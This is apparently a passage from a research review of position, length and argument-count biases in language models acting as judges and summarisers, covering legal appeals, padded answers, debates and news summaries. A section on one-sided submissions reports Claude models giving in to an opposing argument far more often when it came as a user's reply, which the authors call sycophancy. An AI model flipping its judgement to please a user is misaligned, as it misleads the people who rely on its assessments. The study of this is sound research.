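Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, was right in both orders on 43% of the 1,858 pairs and in only one order on 47% (871 pairs). On JudgeBench, the same model's verdict changed with the order on 2% of pairs. The best newer models did better but were still affected by the order. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 78% of pairs and in only one order on roughly 16% to 20%.

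These rates are higher than we should expect for proposals in general, because the researchers removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders. Some of the planted flaws were also unconvincing. The researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample reviewed by people with graduate training. Even so, the results show that models from 2026 can be very sensitive to order when two texts are nearly identical and the difference takes judgement to assess.

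When a model was right in only one order, the sound proposal usually came first. A model that favoured the first proposal would produce this pattern even if it never detected the flaw. To check, Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind these correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a problem in 92% of its cases, so most of these answers were not lucky guesses.

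The check covered only the order in which the model was right, so it doesn't show why the model was wrong in the other order. The model may have missed the flaw, or it may have detected the flaw but not counted it against the answer.

Some of the models' reasoning suggests that order can change how a model interprets a flaw it has noticed, and order may also change whether the model notices one. One flawed proposal left certain failures out of a win rate. The model wrote that this exclusion raised a red flag when the sound version came first, but that it dealt with the issue perfectly when the flawed version came first. In other cases, models named the relevant problem and then dismissed it as standard practice, or took the extra detail in the flawed version as a sign of rigour.

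Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts the standard a model uses to judge the sound one. This resembles Asch's explanation of primacy in people, though neither idea was tested directly here.

Scoring each proposal alone prevents the order of the two versions from affecting the verdict, but it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Seeing both versions evidently helps a model find the difference between them.

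Among pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders, several models, especially the Claude Opus models, still reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound proposal came second. A swap test would count these pairs as unaffected because the verdict didn't change.

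## Can the order, length or number of arguments decide a dispute?

The order of the two sides' arguments can decide a close legal dispute when a language model is the judge. In the main study of this question, there is good evidence of this effect for 13 of the 20 judges tested, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1. The effects of length and number are less predictable. Padding an argument helps it with some models and hurts it with others, and having more arguments is correlated with winning for some judges and with losing for others.

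### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

To find questions on which competent lawyers disagree, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal decisions in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and a statement of the central legal question.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 submissions and were told to keep each one to 300 words. The judges were 20 set-ups, mostly the same models with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission for each party, reasoned step by step and named a winner.

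The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive one between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge, even though they drew their sides at random.

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reversed the parties in every case between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. This was the most uneven pairing, so order was tested against a real difference between the submissions. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. The published fractions imply about 116 cases per judge.

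Reversing the order of the parties' arguments also reversed the order of their names in the closing question, which asked the judge to choose between them. Part of the effect may therefore come from the order of the names rather than the arguments.

### How much of this is noise?

Some of these changes are rerun noise. As before, each judge's consistency without arguments gives a rough ceiling on it.

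The direction of the changes is a second check that doesn't need this baseline. Noise should favour the party placed first about as often as the party placed second, and the split can be worked out from the published percentages. With its larger thinking budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 232 verdicts on 116 cases, and the party placed first won 101 of them. In 95 cases the same party won in both orders, so the first position won once in each. The other six wins must come from three cases in which the party placed first won both times, which leaves 18 cases in which the party placed second did.

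| Judge | Cases reversed, out of 116 | Whichever party came first won | Whichever party came second won | Most reversals expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 21 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 25 | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 30 | 4 | 26 | 13 |
| Magistral-Small | 44 | 11 | 33 | 48 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 28 | 22 | 6 | 24 |
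| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67 | 35 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 20 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 13 | 8 | 5 | 17 |

Checking only the number of reversals, or only their direction, would miss some order effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed barely more cases than noise could explain, but 23 of its 25 reversals favored the party placed second, a split that chance would almost never produce. GPT-5-nano reversed far too many cases for noise to explain, although its reversals were divided almost evenly between the party placed first and the party placed second.

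Suttle and Lillis claim that the order effect exceeds ordinary instability, and at least one of the two checks supports this for 13 of the 20 judges. These include both settings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, and also Mistral-Small. For the other seven, which include both settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, the data can't separate an order effect from noise. These judges may still have one, since a modest effect would be easy to miss in 116 cases.

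The count of biased judges also needs correcting. Suttle and Lillis report significant position bias in eight set-ups, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Their own table supports only seven, because one of the eight is Gemini, whose wins were close to an even split. (They had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro for this test, so the text may describe the older model.)

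However, their test treats every verdict as an independent coin toss, although a case whose verdict stays the same when the parties swap places can't favour either position. If we count only the cases where the verdict changed, 12 set-ups favour one position more than chance would usually allow, eight the second party and four the first. One of these results could easily be due to chance among 20 tests, and the cases aren't fully independent because they all come from the same 15 disputes. Still, the bias is big enough to matter to a litigant. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, a party won 41% of the time when it came first and 59% when it came second.

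Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how much models' answers vary when the same prompt is rerun with the arguments included, which Suttle and Lillis did not. They sent 500 US appeal cases with split decisions to three models from 2024, 20 times each, with the temperature at zero and the parties always in the same order. Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once across the 20 runs in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

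These figures overstate the noise in a swap test, because a case counts if even one answer in 20 differs from the rest. For GPT-4o, they imply that two runs would disagree between 4% and 23% of the time. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

Running each case 20 times in each order, with both submissions included, would settle how much order adds for each judge.

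### Hearing one side or both

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the advocate's quality but the most affected by the order of the arguments. A judge can resist a skilled advocate because it has its own view of the law, or because it can't tell a strong submission from a weak one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide without any arguments, then showed it a GPT-5.1 submission for the side it had ruled against. The judge either saw the case afresh with only that submission or received the submission as a user's reply to its first answer.

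| Judge | Changed its answer when it saw the case afresh | Changed its answer when the submission was a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Mistral-Small | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

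GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in response to a single opposing submission in 82% of cases, about twice the rate that noise could explain, so its original verdict was evidently not firm. When it read two opposing submissions, their effects probably cancelled out, and order and chance could then influence the verdict. A model that seems hard to persuade in a two-sided test may therefore be a poor judge, and Suttle and Lillis reasonably conclude that such models are unsuitable as judges.

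The Claude models were much more likely to change their answer when the submission was a reply to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. This suggests that if someone describes one side of a dispute to Claude, asks for its view and then adds the other side, Claude may favor the second side because it came last. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since no judge received the two sides in separate turns.

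When several models debate and then decide the answer by majority vote, speaking first can be an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) put a strong model in a group with two weaker ones. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had much more influence on the final answer, and the group was more accurate. One plausible reason is that the later speakers also vote, so an early argument can persuade them before they have settled on an answer. A separate judge, by contrast, hears every argument before deciding.

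### Does the side with more arguments win?

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a theory of persuasion in people, which predicts that the number of arguments matters mainly to distracted listeners, who may take a large number as a sign of a strong case. Engaged listeners weigh the quality of the arguments.

Suttle and Lillis used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count the separate arguments in each submission. Because of the 300-word limit, a side that made more arguments generally had fewer words for each, so this tests the number of arguments more than length. As an advocate, Claude averaged 4.3 arguments per submission, and the other advocates averaged between 3.5 and 3.8.

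When one side had more arguments, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode chose that side 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller thinking budget chose it only 43% of the time. Eight set-ups showed a significant preference. GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning and all four Qwen set-ups favoured the side with more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favoured the side with fewer. A regression on the number of arguments gave a significant result for 12 judges, ten of which favoured more.

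The argument counts are unreliable. Two human annotators agreed on the number of arguments in only one of 50 submissions, because one of them divided the text more finely. An advocate with a strong case also has more points to make, so the number of arguments may reflect the strength of the case. Gemini wrote the fewest arguments as an advocate, so the Gemini judges may have favoured a style like their own. Researchers would have to add or remove arguments in the same submission to find out whether the number itself matters.

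Using more than one type of argument mattered even less. Advocates who did so won at most 4% more often than expected, and the difference was significant for only three judges.

Results varied more clearly with the type of argument. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did best, and those that relied mainly on its purpose did worst. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may appeal to purpose when they have nothing better, so their weak position may explain the losses. Submissions that opened with a precedent also did well on average, though not with Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody rearranged the arguments within a submission, so this isn't evidence that moving a precedent to the front would help.

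The model judges' preferences only partly matched those of two law graduates. The graduates compared 180 pairs of submissions and agreed on only 100, not far above chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, whereas the model judges consistently did.

### Longer arguments with nothing added

A longer argument may contain more reasons or just more words, and many experiments on persuasion don't separate the two. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models usually became better at persuading other models when they could write more, but they could also use the extra length to add reasons. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) limited rival answers to between 30 and 300 words. Most of its judges, which were fairly small models, were least likely to confidently choose a false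 answer at about 90 to 120 words. Above that length, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead, but Phi-4 did not.

The same problem affects a recent study of people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between models about who had committed a crime in a detective story. Making one side wordier moved verdicts about 11 points towards it, but that side was also given an extra supporting reason. So few people saw those debates that the shift could also be due to chance.

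Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from substance. For 50 questions, a model expanded an answer to nearly three times its length without adding any facts. For another 25, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version contained more information. Five judges compared the versions and could call a tie.

All five models chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time, but they differed on padding. The share of verdicts for the padded version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, though with only 50 pairs both could easily be chance. A judge can therefore favour padding even if it reliably chooses the more complete answer.

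The newest judges seem to penalize padding instead. Lukassen and colleagues padded one of two answers to each of 500 questions and counted the verdicts that changed, after subtracting rerun noise. An earlier benchmark had padded only the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalizes padding look perfectly reliable. They therefore repeated the test with the padding on the better answer. The padding changed clearly more than 5 in 100 verdicts for all five judges from 2026, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, rewarded padding.

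Padding can make an answer less clear, which is some reason to mark it down. But the researchers intended the padded answer to remain the better one, and the judges sometimes penalized padding enough that this answer lost. The difference from Soumik's results may come from newer models or from the instruction about length, which Soumik's basic prompt didn't include.

Repetition can change a model's answer even though it adds length without new content. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), repeating a wrong answer over three turns led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abandon a correct one in 32% of cases on average. Logical arguments raised this to 40%. For the open models tested, which were mostly smaller, the rate was 76% with repetition alone, and more elaborate persuasion often didn't raise it.

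In a conversation, though, repetition also shows that the user insists, and the model may be responding to that insistence. None of these experiments tested the effect of padding one party's submission in a legal dispute. If the newest judge models treat submissions as they treat answers, a litigant who pads a strong case may weaken it.

### Ranking the arguments within a debate

A debate with many speakers also raises the question of how well each argument survives the replies to it. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, had four models rank the arguments in 19 online debates and in the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

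The researchers compared each ranking with one from a formal method that uses only the links between arguments. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5, and each attack reduces its target's score by a fraction equal to the attacker's score. One unanswered attack lowers an argument's score from 0.5 to 0.25. If a third argument then attacks the attacker, the attacker's score falls to 0.25 and the original argument's score rises to 0.375. Supporting arguments raise scores in a similar way. An argument's length and place in the debate have no effect on its score.

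With a simple instruction, the models' rankings of the online debates had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the formal rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

Sanayei and colleagues then divided the arguments into quarters by length and again by position. These are the correlations with the formal ranking:

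| Arguments | Simple instruction | Worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Second quarter by length | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Third quarter by length | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Longest quarter | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Earliest quarter | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter by position | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter by position | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Latest quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The better prompt almost removed the differences by length, but not those by position. Sanayei and colleagues call both patterns biases, but the figures measure agreement with the formal ranking, so they don't show whether the models placed long or early arguments too high or too low. The figures may also be noisy, since the online debates averaged only 13 arguments, or about three per quarter.

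The formal ranking is also an imperfect standard. It gives every argument the same starting score, however plausible, so a model that uses background knowledge to rank a false claim low may score worse as a result.

Debates with more arguments were harder to rank. In the play, the correlation with the simple instruction was 0.25 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.10 for the act with 39 and −0.02 for the act with 33. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three acts of one play, and the acts differ in more than their number of arguments.

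Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the debates for one model, Llama 3 70B, but kept the links between arguments the same. The formal ranking didn't change, but the model usually agreed with it less. With worked examples and reasoning, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 for the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 for the play. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on the natural flow of the conversation than on the structure of the argument.

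The model probably does rely on the flow of the arguments, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. It received only a numbered list, with nothing to show which arguments were replies to which, so shuffling may have removed clues that a human reader would need too.

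## Does order change what a model concludes from many sources?

Order can change the conclusion a model draws from several sources. The clearest evidence comes from medical diagnosis, where rearranging the same findings changed models' answers. The evidence on summaries is weaker. In one study, summaries of opposing news articles were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Two other studies found no effect of position, but their measures could have missed an effect that matters.

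### Summaries of opposing news articles

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, sorted 120 American news articles on abortion into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash received every set in all six possible orders. Each time, it had to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

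Ma compared each overview with each of its three source articles using three automatic measures. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in two texts, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the overview.

An article scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher on BERTScore when it came first than when it came second or third. This held for supportive, neutral and opposing articles. BERTScores for second and third place did not differ detectably. Position made no significant difference on ROUGE-L or SummaC.

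The BERTScore result is unlikely to be due to chance, but its practical meaning is unclear. Position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, and a summary can share an article's vocabulary without supporting its view. BERTScore also uses a model that can process only 512 tokens. Ma describes splitting long articles to fit this limit for SummaC but not for BERTScore, so BERTScore may have compared the summary with little more than the opening of a long article.

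The other two measures don't rule out an effect of order. SummaC gave low scores in every position, and Ma explains that it can't detect a subtle preference unless the summary keeps explicit statements from the article. The statistical test was also fairly insensitive because it compared all the scores from first position with all those from second and third, instead of comparing each article's scores across positions. Differences between articles therefore added scatter that could hide a small effect. On ROUGE-L, the result for articles supporting abortion rights fell just short of significance.

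Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, ran a larger test and found no effect. They gave 13 open models articles about 181 news events, with three to nine articles per event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Each model summarised each event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article first. The summaries' word overlap with their sources hardly changed. No model's overlap scores differed by more than 0.017 between the four arrangements, and most scores were between 0.30 and 0.38.

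But this overlap is a single score for all the articles together, so it can't show whether a summary moved towards one of them. Suppose a summary always scores 0.40 against the first article and 0.36 against each of two others. The average is 0.373 whichever article comes first, although the summary is always closest to the first. Ma scored summaries against each article separately and could detect this, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

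Huang and colleagues also scored political fairness in five ways, and these scores have a similar weakness. One score is the gap between the most and least represented political leanings. Suppose a summary is 50% left-leaning, 30% centrist and 20% right-leaning when a left-leaning article comes first, and the left and right shares swap when a right-leaning article comes first. The gap is 30 points both times, so the score doesn't change even though the slant has reversed.

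Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this problem with product reviews in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. One system's summaries might nearly always over-represent negative reviews, while another's over-represent negative and positive reviews equally often. If the individual summaries are equally lopsided, both systems get the same average unfairness score. Their solution, Coverage Parity, records which side each summary favours and averages over many summaries, which reveals the first system's consistent bias towards negative reviews.

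Even Coverage Parity would not detect a pure order effect. If a model always favours the side that comes first, and researchers counterbalance the order, each side benefits half the time and the average bias towards either side is zero. To detect the effect, researchers have to record which side each summary favoured and which side came first.

Huang and colleagues ran 195 tests for differences in fairness between a random order and one that put a chosen article first. None was significant, and they conclude that position is not a significant concern for these measures. But if order had no effect, about one test in 20, or roughly ten of the 195, should still have been significant by chance. The p-values should also have averaged 0.5, but they averaged 0.61. This pattern would arise if the tests treated scores for the same 181 events as if they came from unrelated events, which makes real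 differences harder to detect. Still, most of the differences were small. The largest was for Qwen2.5-72B, where 51% of sentences were neutral in tone with a centrist article first and 57% with a right-leaning one first. With only one run per arrangement, this difference could easily be noise.

How the sources are grouped may matter more than the position of any one of them. Ma describes a 2024 experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first. A preference for early material benefits one side when the list is sorted, but it would do little to favour either side in a well-mixed list, where both have some early comments and some late ones.

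### A thousand comments on one question

Public consultations can involve thousands of short comments instead of a few articles. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including tipping, tariffs and health insurance. To learn what people want from a summary, they had another 4,500 people write an opinion and then rate a model's summary of other people's opinions. Participants rated how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

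The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries that 18 models had written from between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100 and then levelled off.

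Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale people used. It is also about as large as the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

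The gap also appeared when the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. Those opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest, while the difference for opinions picked at random was only 0.001. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, but DeliberationJudge's scoring might, because it could underrate how well a summary represents an unusually worded opinion. A summary may also be right to give a rare view less space, though people whose views it leaves out still have reason to object.

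Zhu and colleagues used the same 1,000-comment lists to test the effect of order. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments on each question and then all 1,000. The researchers plotted how well the summaries represented each comment against its position in the list, averaging over groups of 20 comments. The curves rose and fell without a consistent trend, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting.

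They do not mention shuffling the lists, so apparently each comment kept the same place and the test never compared the same comment in different places. The test can still be informative. If the comments were in no particular order and models mostly ignored late ones, scores should fall towards the end of the list. A steady fall as large as the 0.08 minority gap would probably have been visible.

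A smaller or more local effect could have gone unnoticed. If individual comments typically score 0.15 above or below the average, the average for a group of 20 would vary by about 0.03 through chance alone, which could hide an advantage of that size for the first 20 comments. The researchers looked for a consistent rise or fall, so they could also have missed a dip in the middle.

The existing data might allow a better test. The 500th comment was last in the short list and halfway through the long one, so it has a score for each position. The longer list also had twice as many comments to cover, but that should have lowered the scores of early comments too. If scores fell more for comments near the 500th than for comments near the start, position would be a likely reason. Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

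### The disagreement over what Zhu and colleagues found

The revised paper contradicts itself about the effect of order. Its introduction still lists sensitivity to input order among the main findings, along with the under-representation of minority views, and calls both systematic biases. But the appendix with the order test reports no consistent trend.

*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate, repeats the introduction's version. In discussing the risks, it says the 2025 study demonstrated both the under-representation of minorities and sensitivity to input order. Pei and Pentland also co-wrote that study, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the description.

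The data support the claim about minority views but not the claim about order. Because the comments apparently stayed in the same order throughout, the data can't show whether models are sensitive to the order of public comments.

### Beliefs and final answers

A summary might not state a conclusion, which makes it hard to measure whether order changed the model's conclusion. Igoe and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model for a probability when they moved one strong result to different positions in a list of ten.

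Four of their seven models moved further towards the hypothesis when the strong result came first. Two moved less, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear difference. The four that moved further are all versions of Qwen3-30B, so this doesn't mean that most models favour early evidence. The largest effect was in a version that the researchers had retrained to output a probability directly, without writing any text. Putting the strong result first instead of later was enough to raise the probability it gave the hypothesis from 50% to 56%.

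Written reasoning reduced the advantage of first place by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3-30B and in a version trained to give accurate probabilities. In the trained version, this turned a small preference for the first place into a small preference for later ones. Similarly, *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed correct evidence before or after conflicting evidence and found that order generally affected reasoning models less, and OpenAI's o3-mini least. Order had more effect on some small models, such as Qwen3-8B, which did notably better when the correct evidence came first.

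Igoe and colleagues also tested whether models combine opposing evidence consistently. They showed each model a supporting result, an equally strong opposing result, and then both together. If a model is consistent, the pair should shift its belief by the sum of the two separate shifts. GPT-5.6-sol missed this sum by 0.26 decibans, but Qwen3-30B without written reasoning missed it by 7.54, the difference between a belief of 50% and 85%. That error is about ten times the advantage Qwen3-30B gave to the first position.

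The researchers presented each opposing pair in both orders, which amounts to a swap test on conflicting evidence. But they averaged the two answers to cancel any order effect, and they report only the average.

A model's final answer can also change without its stated beliefs showing it. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models diagnosed patients from findings that arrived one at a time. For each case, the researchers chose a point, rearranged the findings before it in up to four ways, and left the later findings in place. The final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

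This is partly because the models could submit a diagnosis early, so changing the order could also change which findings they had seen when they decided. A fairer comparison includes only the cases in which the model reached the chosen point in both orders, having seen the same findings. In those cases, the probabilities that models gave the possible diagnoses were very similar on average, but the final diagnoses still differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of comparisons. These figures exclude Qwen3-8B, which usually diagnosed too early to be included. Some of the differences may be random variation that would also appear if the same order were run twice. Even so, a test that recorded only the probabilities would have suggested that order hardly mattered.

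Order tends to matter more when several listed sources conflict, at least in small models. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers shuffled the evidence to see whether its influence would spread more evenly, the first piece still contributed 1.6 to 2 times as much as the second. All six small models that Han and colleagues tested with pairs of health web pages were also more accurate when the correct page came first.

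Some of these tasks might lead any reasoner to a different answer in a different order. Lei and Cooper (2026) checked for this in *Elicitation Matters* by revealing points on an unknown curve one at a time and having GPT, Llama and Qwen models predict the rest. When the same points came in a different order, the models' predictions could change, while a standard statistical method reached the same final state. The models answered without written reasoning, so they may have done worse than they would in normal use.

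### What the measures can miss

The studies of summaries mostly measured coverage or similarity, and both can stay the same while the message changes. Suppose the town considering closing Mill Street to cars gives a model 40 comments and receives this summary: "Some shopkeepers expect to lose customers, but most residents would welcome a safer street." Given the same comments in another order, the model writes: "Most residents would welcome a safer street, but some shopkeepers expect to lose customers."

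Both summaries contain the same points from the commenters, so a measure of coverage could rate them the same. But the first reads as mild support for the closure and the second as a warning against it. If the model then adds a recommendation, it might advise the town to go ahead in one case and to wait in the other.

| Study | What the researchers rearranged | What they scored | What could change unnoticed |
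|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | Three articles, in all six orders | Similarity to each article | Which side the summary favours |
| Huang and colleagues | Which article came first | Overall similarity and fairness | One side's gain at another's expense |
| Zhu and colleagues | Apparently nothing | Coverage of each comment | Emphasis, framing and any recommendation |
| Igoe and colleagues | One strong result among ten | Average stated probability | Opposite shifts in different cases, or a different final answer |
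| *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* | Findings before a chosen point | Diagnosis, and stated probabilities | Changes in how the model explains the diagnosis |

Another limit of the fairness measures in the table is that they capture only the mix of political leanings or opinions in a summary. Readers also notice which claim a sentence presents as its main point and which one comes after "although". People who read both versions side by side, without knowing the order of the comments, could judge this better than a similarity score can.

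### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies took one balanced set of opposing arguments, shuffled it many times, ran each order repeatedly and scored the conclusion. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect 20 comments for closing Mill Street and 20 against, matched for length and for how convincing people find them. The model would write a summary, then rate the proposal from 0 (reject) to 100 (approve). Running 50 random orders ten times each would produce 500 answers per model.

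Averaging the ten runs of each order removes most of the rerun noise, but not all of it, so some of the differences between the 50 averages will still be noise. The part due to order is

order variance = variance of the 50 averages − (variance between identical runs ÷ 10)

Suppose ratings from identical runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. With ten runs per order, noise contributes 3.6 to the variance of the orders' average ratings. If those averages have a standard deviation of 5, their variance is 25, so the remaining 21.4 is due to order, which is a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. That is enough to turn many recommendations from approval to rejection for a proposal rated near 50, but it would rarely change the recommendation for one rated near 80.

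The same data would show whether early or late comments count for more. If ratings are higher in shuffles where the supportive comments come earlier on average, the model has a primacy effect. If they are lower, it has a recency effect. Researchers would still need the overall variance, because the effect of order can also depend on which comments are next to each other.

Random shuffles alone would understate the risk because they usually mix the two sides well. Only about one shuffle in 15 would put eight or more comments from the same side in the first ten places. Real lists can be much less evenly mixed, for instance when a campaign group's members all send their comments on the first day. The experiment should therefore also include lists with all the supportive comments first and lists with all the opposing comments first, again with repeated runs.

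The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a set of comments in which one side clearly has the better arguments. A model that rates every proposal at 50 would show no order effect on the balanced set, but a rating of 50 on the second set would show that it wasn't weighing the comments.

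## Do order effects carry over from one model or prompt to another?

An order effect in one model is a good reason to look for one in another, but it doesn't reliably predict which position the second model will favour or how strongly. The effect can reverse direction when the same model gets a different task, and rewording the prompt can make it several times larger or smaller. Nobody has shown that order affects different models on the same items, though the affected items may well overlap where the decision is close.

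A study can support one of these claims without the others. Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers in both orders. One judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20 pairs, and the other picks whichever comes second on 20 pairs. The effect is the same size in both judges but runs in opposite directions. If both judges had picked the first answer on 20 pairs, size and direction would match, but the judges could still have anywhere from none to all 20 of those pairs in common. Chance alone would give them about four.

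### The same model can favour either end

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented city names. They used 200 pairs of each kind, showed every pair in both orders and worded the question in 50 ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first baby name 82% of the time, but the first city name only 51% of the time. GPT-5-mini chose the first baby name 51% of the time and the first city name only 39% of the time.

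The form of the question can also reverse the direction of the order effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points in an open-ended restatement of its view, but towards the last by 23.3 points when the question was yes or no.

Closely related models can differ too. On four-option multiple-choice questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often, while Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. ChatGPT favoured the second of two answers when it scored them, but *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) found that it favoured labels near the start of the list when it classified texts.

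| Model | Task | Place favoured | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Choosing the better of two answers | First | Zheng and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | Scoring two answers out of ten | Second | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | Choosing a label for a text | First | Wang, Cai and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Comparing answers to 29 questions | First | Yagubyan |
| GPT-4o-mini | Comparing news summaries | Second | *BayesJudge* |
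| GPT-5-mini | Restating its view | First | *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* |
| GPT-5-mini | Choosing a city name | Second | Blumer and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Choosing a baby name | First | Blumer and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Comparing news summaries | Second | *BayesJudge* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Deciding appeal cases | Second | Suttle and Lillis |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Comparing summaries, article shown before them | First | Zarei and colleagues |
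| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Comparing summaries, article shown after them | Second | Zarei and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Multiple choice | First | *SCOPE* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Multiple choice | Last | *SCOPE* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summarising three articles | First | Ma |
| Qwen3-30B | Judging a hypothesis from ten results | First | Igoe and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Deciding appeal cases | Second | Suttle and Lillis |

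I chose these rows because they show reversals, so we can't use them to estimate how common reversals are. But they are enough to rule out simple generalisations such as "Claude favours whatever comes last".

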